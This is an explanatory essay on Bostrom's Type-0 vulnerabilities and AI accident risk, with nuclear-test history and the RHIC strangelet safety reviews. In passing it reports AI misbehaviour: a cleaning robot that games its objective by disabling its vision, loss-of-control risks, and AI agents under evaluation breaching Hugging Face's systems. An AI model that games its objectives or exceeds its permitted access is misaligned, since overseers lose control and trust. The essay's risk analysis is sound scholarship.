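# Type-0 "surprising strangelets" vulnerabilities and AI accident risk

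## What are Type-0 vulnerabilities and AI accidents?

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden hazard so severe that its discovery devastates civilization by default, although nobody wants that result. An AI accident is harm caused by an artificial intelligence system behaving in a way its developers or users did not intend. The first term comes from philosophical work on catastrophic risk, and the second from machine-learning research and AI policy. A Type-0 catastrophe resembles a very large accident in that the people involved do not mean harm, but the first term classifies technologies and the second classifies events.

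### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

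He uses "technology" very broadly, so that a scientific idea, an ideology or a way of organizing an institution could in principle be a black ball. The definition is narrower in requiring the destruction to be self-inflicted. European ships and weapons destroyed societies in the Americas and Australia, but these cases don't count because those societies had not invented the technology.

It was luck that nuclear weapons are hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. Any capable science student could then have destroyed a city, and no government could have rid the world of glass,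 metal and batteries.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, the claim is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because it might sufficiently leave that condition.

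The semi-anarchic default condition is, more or less, the world as it is now, and Bostrom gives it three features:

- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states, least of all when they see vital security interests at stake.
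- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would help to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

The "semi" is there because anarchy comes in degrees. Murder still happens in well-run states that forbid it, but civilization can survive this as long as a single murderer cannot kill very many people.

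Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the world's population is now about 1.2 billion people. That percentage is more than double the share killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. The economic threshold also far exceeds the Great Depression, in which the world economy shrank by perhaps 15 per cent at most and soon regained most of what it had lost.

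Bostrom doesn't limit the hypothesis to extinction because he is asking whether the dangers of staying in the semi-anarchic condition could outweigh the objections to leaving it. Leaving it might require far more surveillance or something close to a world government. Someone who loathes both might still accept them to prevent a nuclear holocaust that left survivors. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but sets it aside.

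### Four types, and the strangelet

Bostrom sorts the ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable into four types, each with a nickname.

- **Type-1 ("easy nukes"):** a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- **Type-2a ("safe first strike"):** powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to act in ways that do so, or that risk it.
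- **Type-2b ("worse global warming"):** a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"):** a technology carries a hidden risk such that the default outcome of its discovery is inadvertent devastation, where "inadvertent" rules out cases in which the key actors went ahead only because they could not coordinate.

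The definition of Type-0, unlike those of Types 1, 2a and 2b, does not refer to the semi-anarchic default condition. A Type-0 disaster can happen without terrorists, an arms race or large numbers of polluters. Bostrom describes it as the limiting case of Type-1, in which the number of ill-intentioned people required is zero. Normally responsible people give a new technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny, decide to use it, and cause a catastrophe by mistake.

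The nickname comes from particle physics. The protons and neutrons in ordinary atoms are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical particle that would contain up, down and strange quarks in roughly equal numbers. Known particles containing strange quarks are unstable, but physicists have conjectured since the 1970s that a large enough strangelet might be stable, even more stable than an ordinary nucleus. If so, a strangelet might convert ordinary matter it touched into more strange matter, which could then convert whatever it touched.

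Atomic nuclei are positively charged, so they would repel a positively charged strangelet, and most models predict that strangelets in their lowest-energy state would be positive. A dangerous strangelet would be negatively charged and would have to last long enough to meet a nucleus. Searches in cosmic rays and at particle accelerators have not confirmed a strangelet of any charge.

In the scenario behind the nickname, a high-energy physics experiment sets off this conversion and destroys the planet. Bostrom uses it as an illustration and reports that analyses give it a completely negligible chance. He chose it because it is simple, in that the physicists want knowledge, are not racing an enemy to the discovery, and cause harm only because everyone got a fact about matter wrong.

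### Accidents in AI

The accident category started much smaller. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave an early definition of accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts a cleaning robot's possible failures by where the design went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective function, the formula for scoring results that the robot learns to maximize. A robot scored only on speed may knock over a vase because the direct route is faster, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its vision. In a second group of failures, the designer knows what good behavior is but is unable to check it often enough. For example, the robot should throw away a candy wrapper and keep a stray phone,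 but it can't ask the staff about every object. A third group comes from the learning process. The robot may experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet, or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous.

None of this requires a powerful machine. Public discussion of AI accidents at the time focused on superintelligent systems with badly specified goals, and Amodei and colleagues thought this focus could lead to needlessly speculative debate. They preferred to treat accidents as practical engineering problems, which they expected to matter more as systems grew more capable and autonomous.

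Their paper also describes an accident more loosely, as a case where a designer has a task in mind and the deployed system produces "harmful and unexpected results". "Unexpected" is not quite the same as "unintended", since people can expect a harm without wanting it.

By 2019, writers on AI policy commonly divided the risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe both in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Accident risks involve harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and the typical case is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they act with malice, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election or turning a drone into a mobile bomb.

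Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents missed a great deal, because both categories focus on the last link in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that went wrong. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and how those incentives in turn affect the technology. Their example is the European railway system of 1914. On one reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization and so helped cause the First World War. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

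One of their AI examples is close to Bostrom's Type-2a. If AI let a state track its rival's missile submarines, each side might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Bostrom also uses submarine tracking in his "safe first strike" scenario, and in both accounts the danger can arise without a malfunction.

The structural view can also change how we explain a seemingly simple accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers under competitive pressure had turned off its emergency braking.

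The terms have changed since then more than the risks they describe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organizations, groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions, the counterpart to accidents, are cases where AI systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". They include both failures of reliability, such as invented legal citations and wrong medical advice, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible.

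"Systemic" is a less exact match for "structural". Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for risks from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, such as lost jobs. A race between two laboratories with an unreleased system would be structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, even without widespread deployment. Bengio and colleagues add that their three headings overlap and do not cover everything.

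The term "accident" is still in use. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, defines accidents as harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, which is nearly Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wording. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the idea to whole civilizations and uses "accidental" to mean that nobody intended the harm, not that the system behaved randomly or had a broken part. A system can carry out its task very effectively and still cause what its designers were trying to avoid.

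### What each category sorts

The label "Type-0" classifies a technology by what its discovery does, by default, to the civilization that discovers it. The definition includes scale, so a technology whose hidden flaw kills a thousand people is not Type-0, even if its inventors meant no harm. A technology can be Type-0 before anyone has discovered it.

The label "accident" applies to a harmful event, or the risk of one, based on how the harm came about, not how large it was. A dented car can qualify, and so can something like the breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating, the subject of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). A technology can have thousands of accidents and still be a white ball, as the car arguably is.

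A catastrophe large enough to count as Type-0 may not fully fit the AI definition of an accident, which places the fault in a system's behavior. In the strangelet scenario, the accelerator does what its engineers built it to do, but they are wrong about the matter it acts on. The disaster is still an accident in the everyday sense that nobody intended it.

Three different tests are at work in all this, and a given case can pass one and fail another.

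1. **Intent:** did anyone mean to cause the harm? The accident category rests on this test, and it is what separates accidents from malicious misuse.
2. **Foresight:** did anyone see the harm coming, at least as a serious possibility? The "hidden" in Bostrom's definition of Type-0 depends on the answer.
3. **Destructiveness by default:** would the discovery of the technology normally end in devastation, even in the hands of responsible people who mean well?

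## What makes a catastrophe Type-0 and not merely unintended?

An unintended, unforeseen disaster that devastates civilization is Type-0 only if it also meets Bostrom's requirement about coordination, which is that the people who went ahead would have done so even without a rival to beat. He arrives at this requirement through two episodes in the history of nuclear weapons, one in which physicists correctly calculated that a bomb would not burn up the atmosphere and another in which they badly miscalculated a bomb's power.

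### Trinity and Castle Bravo

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the Manhattan Project's physicists, realized that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth, like those at the center of the sun. Such heat could conceivably start a self-sustaining thermonuclear reaction in the surrounding air or water. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations. These indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and in 1945 the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, confirmed this.

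Air is mostly nitrogen, and at high enough temperatures nitrogen nuclei react with each other and release energy. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air has to gain more energy than it loses. The main loss is radiation from electrons, which escapes because air is transparent. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculations in a 1946 report and found that the losses always exceeded the gains. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such energies, so they deliberately made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The margin of safety still shrank at the highest temperatures, but according to a passage from the report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than those under consideration could reach those temperatures.

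The report concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, and that an unlimited spread is even less likely, but it closes with the caveat that the complexity of the argument and the lack of a satisfactory experimental basis "make further work on the subject highly desirable". Hans Bethe, another Los Alamos physicist, later remembered the result as much firmer. In a 1991 interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, he said Konopinski had shown that ignition was "incredibly impossible". The written caveat is probably the better guide to what the physicists could justify at the time, since Bethe was speaking after decades of much larger explosions.

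On March 1, 1954, the United States tested the Castle Bravo bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. It used a new lithium-based fuel, and the designers assumed that only one of the two important isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion. In fact the other, lithium-7, contributed more energy. Bostrom gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the prediction at 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo the largest U.S. nuclear explosion* puts it at roughly 5 to 6. All three give the actual yield as 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and nearly double the top of Bostrom's range. The yield was so far above the prediction because most of the extra energy came from a reaction the designers had left out.

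Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

Bostrom thinks we can count ourselves lucky that physicists were wrong about Castle Bravo's yield and not about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Nielsen (2026) expresses the same relief in *Which Future?*, a talk on the risks of powerful technologies. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the air, and this had been as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7, Trinity would have ended all life on Earth in 1945. Bostrom calls this scenario "Castle Bravissimo".

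The scenario requires the physicists' work, as well as nature, to have been different. They assumed the worst about a nitrogen reaction that nobody had measured, whereas the designers of the 1954 bomb assumed that lithium-7 would do very little. The nitrogen calculation was therefore probably harder to get dangerously wrong. Bostrom's thought experiment still works, because he stipulates that the mistake was easy to make, but the difference is a reason not to use the 1954 error to judge how close the world came to catastrophe in 1945.

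### Why an accident is not enough

Bostrom says that each new invention could conceivably bring accidental devastation. The chance is usually negligible, but it could be significant when a technology disturbs nature in a new way or creates conditions without historical precedent. He therefore adds Type-0 to his typology to cover technologies whose hidden risk makes "inadvertent civilizational devastation" the normal result of discovering them.

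Bostrom says Castle Bravissimo is not a perfect example of a Type-0 vulnerability. He imagines that careful calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and the oceans, and that ten more years of study would have settled whether the real chance was zero or one. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait those ten years. (In a footnote, Bostrom asks why not permanently.) But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project, and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk of destroying the world. They might have tested the bomb anyway, to make a Nazi monopoly less likely.

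It's hard to know what they would have done. According to the writer Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton told Oppenheimer that all work on the bomb should stop if there was even the slightest chance of this catastrophe. Inside Science quotes the remark that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. The German armaments minister Albert Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and Bostrom notes that this may have further dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb. So the Germans may have been less reckless than the Americans would have assumed. That would not have helped, because fear of a reckless rival can drive a race even if the rival is cautious.

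Nobody in the 1 per cent version wants to destroy anything, so the disaster is an accident in the ordinary sense. But the key actors have strategic reasons to take a risk they would rather avoid, so Bostrom classes this version as Type-2a, with the qualification that the harm is possible rather than certain. The risk is what economists call an externality, because it falls on everyone on Earth, including people who had no part in the decision. Bostrom suggests in a note that a race to build superintelligence could have the same structure.

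Bostrom excludes such cases from Type-0 by using "inadvertent" to mean that the disaster comes from "bad luck, not coordination failure". The key actors would proceed even if they were adequately coordinated, because they believe that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the costs exceed their expectations by enough to devastate civilization.

This coordination condition matters because it changes what could prevent the disaster. If the Americans and Germans are each going ahead with the test out of fear of the other, an enforceable agreement between them removes the reason to take the risk. But an agreement might not help if both have misunderstood how nitrogen behaves, because they could still run the test together, believing it to be safe.

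The coordination condition also separates Type-0 from Type-2a. Bostrom's description of Type-0 as Type-1 without the ill-intentioned people can't do this by itself, because the 1 per cent version of Castle Bravissimo, a Type-2a case, doesn't need ill-intentioned people either.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes an imaginary planet that shows how close Type-0 can be to Type-1. The planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coating. Its inhabitants have rarely seen fire, because carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. Anyone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that consumed everything in its path.

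Nielsen offers the planet as an example of a world whose inhabitants don't suspect it is vulnerable, and does not assign it to one of Bostrom's types. The same planet could fit either of two types, depending on whether people learn about the danger before or after they start the fire. If a curious chemist lights the first spark to see what will happen, the result is very close to Type-0. If the chemist works out the danger on paper first and the knowledge spreads, the planet has a Type-1 problem, because anyone who wants to burn it can.

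The coordination condition depends on what coordinated actors would decide, but Bostrom doesn't specify how much they would know. This matters because haste can keep people from discovering a danger. Suppose that physicists without a war to win would have spent ten more years on the nitrogen problem and discovered that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. If we give the coordinated actors the same beliefs as the hurried ones, they proceed and the disaster is Type-0. If we also give them the ten years, they stop, so the disaster was a coordination failure. The second reading fits the purpose of the condition better, since competition contributes to a disaster when it prevents people from checking their work. It also makes pure Type-0 cases rarer, because people often compete to develop new technologies.

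Bostrom admits that even the strangelet disaster, his cleaner example, is not a pure Type-0 case. The people who fund particle accelerators may care more about satisfying curiosity, and less about safety and practical benefits, than the public whose money they spend. Accelerators could then get more funding than the public would choose to give them. Nations also compete for prestige through basic science. Bostrom thinks these problems confound the strangelet case less than the nuclear one. That seems right, because funders who shared the public's priorities might cancel an experiment to save money, but they would have little reason to cancel it over a danger that, as far as anyone can tell, is negligible.

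### Three gambles in invented units

An example with invented numbers shows what the coordination condition does and what it fails to cover. In the example, devastation causes a loss of 10,000 units. The actors compare a technology's benefit with its expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, and they receive the benefit whether or not devastation occurs.

| Case | Benefit | Chance the actors believe in | True chance | Do coordinated actors proceed? |
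|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | Yes |
| Race | 10 | 1% | 1% | No |
| Open gamble | 200 | 1% | 1% | Yes |

In the hidden-flaw case, which is Type-0, the actors calculate an expected loss of 0.01 and a net gain of 9.99, but the real expected loss is 9,000. Coordination doesn't help, because a united humanity with the same beliefs would make the same calculation and proceed.

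Everybody in the race knows the risk. The expected loss is 100 and the benefit is 10, so coordinated actors stop. In a Type-2a case, a racer might count only 5 per cent of the loss, as would a state with a twentieth of the world's population that ignores deaths abroad. Its expected loss is then 5, which leaves a net gain of 5, so it proceeds. Any racer that counts less than a tenth of the loss would do the same.

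The Manhattan Project's leaders might have reached the same decision without ignoring anyone's losses. If they valued preventing a Nazi monopoly at more than 90 units, the total benefit would exceed the whole loss of 100. An agreement that reliably stopped both sides would remove that extra benefit, since there would be no monopoly to prevent.

It is unclear whether a catastrophe that results from the open gamble is Type-0. The benefit is 200 and the expected loss is 100, so fully informed and coordinated actors take the risk. Then the 1 per cent chance comes up and civilization is devastated. The disaster was bad luck, since nobody intended it and no race caused it.

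Going by the coordination condition alone, the open gamble is a Type-0 catastrophe. It meets Bostrom's requirement that the costs turn out "larger than expected" only in a strained sense. A loss of 10,000 is larger than an expected loss of 100, but the actors made no mistake, and anyone who loses a fair bet could also say the loss was larger than expected. The rest of the definition fits worse. The risk was not hidden, and devastation was not the default outcome if 99 worlds out of 100 would have come through unharmed.

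Whether the case is Type-0 depends partly on what the 1 per cent means. It could be a real chance, like the roll of a hundred-sided die, or it could express uncertainty about a fixed fact, as in Bostrom's own example, where further study would show that the chance of ignition was either zero or one. In that second case, if air does ignite, the first test was certain to cause devastation, and this fact was hidden even though the actors knew they might be wrong. Such a gamble could count as Type-0 if "hidden" means "unresolved", but not if it means "unsuspected".

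The definition is better read as excluding the open gamble, at least when the 1 per cent is a real chance. The gamble isn't Type-2a either, because coordinated actors would go ahead with it. The typology has no obvious place for a large risk that humanity understands and accepts together. A single 1 per cent gamble would hardly make a technology a black ball, but the risks accumulate. After 69 such independent gambles, the chance of at least one disaster passes 50 per cent, and after 300 it is about 95 per cent.

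In a footnote to the coordination condition, Bostrom cites work by the economist Charles Jones on how a rational planner would balance growth against safety when innovation can shorten lives. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, the planner may restrain growth or redirect innovation toward safety. In the example here, a rich society might value the benefit at 50 units instead of 200 and turn the gamble down.

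Under other models, much larger risks are worth taking. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligent AI immediately with never launching it. In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without it and 1,400 more if the launch succeeds. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success adds only 20 years, the limit is about 33 per cent. The model includes only people alive now. Counting future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction, could greatly lower the acceptable risk.

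In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent planner compares total welfare with and without transformative AI. If the planner gives less weight to welfare the further off it is, fast growth now can outweigh extinction later, even when the extinction is certain. If the planner went ahead on that basis, the resulting catastrophe would be unwanted in itself, but it would fit Type-0 poorly because the planner would have foreseen it and no failure of coordination would have caused it.

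### Would better governance help?

The coordination condition is also in tension with the vulnerable world hypothesis, which says that devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilization sufficiently leaves the semi-anarchic default condition. Leaving it would mean much better preventive policing, much stronger global governance or a narrower range of human motives. These changes might not prevent a Type-0 disaster, because the actors mean well, need not break any law and would proceed even when coordinated. For example, a world government that believed the faulty calculation behind an experiment would still approve it.

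This isn't a strict contradiction, because "devastation is extremely likely unless we leave" describes what happens if we stay and doesn't guarantee that leaving will save us. A Type-0 technology could make devastation extremely likely whether we stay or leave, and the hypothesis would still be true. But most readers will take "unless" to imply that leaving would save us, and Bostrom's case for stronger governance depends on leaving offering some protection. Type-0 cases can therefore support the claim that the world is vulnerable without adding much to the case for a world government or mass surveillance.

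Bostrom says that preventive policing and global governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities". A footnote adds that leaders with powerful surveillance might be more or less prone to foolish decisions that increase Type-0 vulnerabilities. He also says that more caution by the pivotal actor could help with Type-0, but only if many less cautious actors did not then acquire the same technology.

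That qualification gives governance a role, but only after somebody has found the hazard. In the hidden-flaw example, suppose extra study reveals the true 90 per cent chance. Coordinated actors would then stop, and so would the racer who counts only 5 per cent of the loss, because the racer's expected loss of 450 is far greater than the benefit of 10. The remaining danger would come from people who are almost indifferent to the loss, or who want it. If the technology is cheap and easy to use, that is a Type-1 problem, and policing could help.

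Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the hypothesis for a related reason. All three features of the semi-anarchic condition matter only after a dangerous technology exists, so Ćirković would rather act earlier, by mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, identifying the black balls, and not developing them. Acting early would be most valuable for Type-0 vulnerabilities, since the first use may cause the catastrophe, but the map would also be least reliable for them. Castle Bravo's designers knew which technology they were testing but lacked one fact about lithium, and a map drawn from their knowledge would have repeated the mistake. Ćirković acknowledges that a complete map may look impossibly complex, but replies that people have often called technical projects impossible shortly before someone completed them. This reply addresses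 the map's size better than it addresses the risk of errors in it.

Better policing would leave at least one vulnerability besides Type-0 untouched. Manheim (2018), in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, suggests that beneficial and mildly harmful technologies could pile up until civilization becomes too fragile to survive a shock. Modern farms, for example, depend on satellites, microchips and remote computers, and farmers may not be able to return to simpler methods quickly if these fail. Small failures might warn people, but engineers get good at preventing them, so the system can grow more complex without anyone examining how it might collapse.

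Such a collapse would be unintended and perhaps unforeseen, and neither preventive policing nor more uniform motives would make it less likely. But it would not meet Bostrom's coordination condition. Companies pay for efficiency and neglect robustness because others would bear much of the harm from a collapse, and Manheim thinks effective global governance could reduce the risk.

Short accounts of Bostrom's paper often leave out the coordination condition. They describe Type-0 as a hidden risk that inadvertently devastates civilization, and may give the ignition of the atmosphere as the example, although Bostrom introduced the condition because that example was not a clear enough case. Looser accounts can leave out Type-0 altogether. Nielsen summarizes the hypothesis as the idea that intelligent species may almost inevitably discover "near-ungovernable technologies" and wipe themselves out,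 and in a later talk describes it as being about cheap and simple "recipes for ruin". Those phrases fit easy nukes well, but not a particle accelerator, which is expensive, hard to build and entirely governable, and which destroys the planet in Bostrom's scenario even though everyone approved its use.

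## How can a hazard be estimated if everyone may have missed it?

Physicists came to study the strangelet hazard partly by accident. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek was trying to calm fears of a black hole when he added, apparently as an afterthought, that strangelets were another possibility. Wilczek thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the worry spread. According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), The Sunday Times ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and the laboratory's director appointed a committee to investigate.

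The committee could examine strangelets only because somebody had mentioned them. If a hazard is hidden, reviewers need either evidence that covers dangers nobody has imagined or a way to allow for their own mistakes.

### The strangelet and the Moon

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a revised version of the committee's report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) found that a catastrophe would require several conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and a collision between heavy nuclei would have to produce a negatively charged strangelet that lasted long enough (about a ten-millionth of a second) to come to rest in ordinary matter.

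If all these conditions held, an ordinary nucleus would capture the strangelet, which would absorb some of the nucleus's protons and neutrons and release energy. The strangelet would then be larger and positively charged. It would pick up electrons until its charge was negative again, attract another nucleus and repeat the process. Growth might stop if the strangelet reached a stable positive form, or if the energy released broke it into unstable pieces. But Jaffe and colleagues could not rule out runaway growth, so their case for safety depended on RHIC never making a dangerous strangelet.

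Jaffe and colleagues had good theoretical reasons to think RHIC wouldn't produce a dangerous strangelet. Strangelets are cold and dense, whereas the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. They also used a model of how particles clump together, fitted to data from an earlier accelerator, to estimate the odds of producing a typical dangerous strangelet at about one in 10⁴⁶ (a 1 followed by 46 zeros) per collision. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the total chance would be around 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

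That figure is reliable only if the model is, so the committee also looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include iron nuclei. The Moon has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to block them. Over 5 billion years, about 10²⁸ iron nuclei have struck other iron nuclei there at the energies of the earlier accelerator, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

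A great advantage of this argument over theory is that it doesn't require knowing how the catastrophe would work. If the collisions on the Moon were the same as those at RHIC, the Moon's survival would also be evidence against dangers that no physicist had thought of.

But RHIC's two beams of gold nuclei meet head-on, so a new particle could be moving slowly. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so any new particle tends to keep moving and may break up in the lunar soil before it can do harm. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by cutting the number of useful collisions by a factor of a million, from 10²⁸ to 10²². If 10²² collisions produced fewer than about one dangerous strangelet, the chance per collision is below 10⁻²², and the chance over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions is below 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

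The upper limit gets much weaker if the lunar collisions have to resemble RHIC's more closely. In the table, "gold" includes other very heavy nuclei.

| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe over ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the earlier accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| "Gold" on iron, at the earlier accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
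| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 |

A bound of 1 places no limit on the risk. Jaffe and colleagues favored the first row because theory suggested that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and that iron was a good enough substitute for gold. They acknowledged that observation alone gave no fully satisfactory limit under worst-case assumptions.

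Three other physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, tried to avoid the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and eventually make them explode. From the observed rate of exploding stars, they derived a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's lifetime. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found several loopholes. For example, a strangelet that decayed after a year would have time to start destroying the Earth, but would be gone long before a star formed around it.

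### How small is small enough?

The first version of the Brookhaven review described risk bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A later version dropped this language after criticism from Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that such bounds are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. They are consistent with a risk of zero, and if current theory is correct, the risk is zero. But if a bound is the only reassurance we have, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the true risk were that high.

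Kent answers by calculating expected deaths. With 6 billion people alive, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a 10⁻⁵ chance to 60,000. Kent thinks RHIC clearly would not have won approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Multiplying probability by deaths is a standard way of comparing risks, though De Rújula called it "absurd" here. Most people would consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as the equivalent number of certain deaths.

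Dar and colleagues had also written that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as the bound allows, the expected number of catastrophes over that period would be one, which means about a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

Kent suspects that a similar mistake led to the "comfortable margin". On the committee's original figures, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon would already have met about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on average, and would almost certainly not have survived. If RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the Moon would have met only one on average, and would have had a 37 per cent chance of escaping. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster but very little evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

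How low the risk should be is harder to settle. British nuclear waste policy accepted at most a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing a handful of people. Kent scales this to the world's population and gets a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. Some people involved at CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser standard, which accepts an artificial risk if it is lower than the risk of a giant asteroid impact, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. Critics can fairly object that the stricter limits ignore the benefits of research, but the point about 120 deaths doesn't depend on them.

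Later evidence was more reassuring. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) updated a 2003 review that had found no danger from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's larger machine near Geneva. It estimated that cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the LHC's entire program of collisions about 100,000 times on the Earth, a billion times on the Sun and 10³¹ times in the visible universe.

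For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues could use results from RHIC. Copper nuclei, which are similar to iron, had behaved much like gold in RHIC's collisions, as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed. The data also supported the idea that strangelets become less likely at higher energies, which Ellis and colleagues planned to test again with the LHC's first thousand or so heavy-ion collisions. The RHIC results strengthened the case that the LHC was safe, but some of the evidence that RHIC was safe came only from running it.

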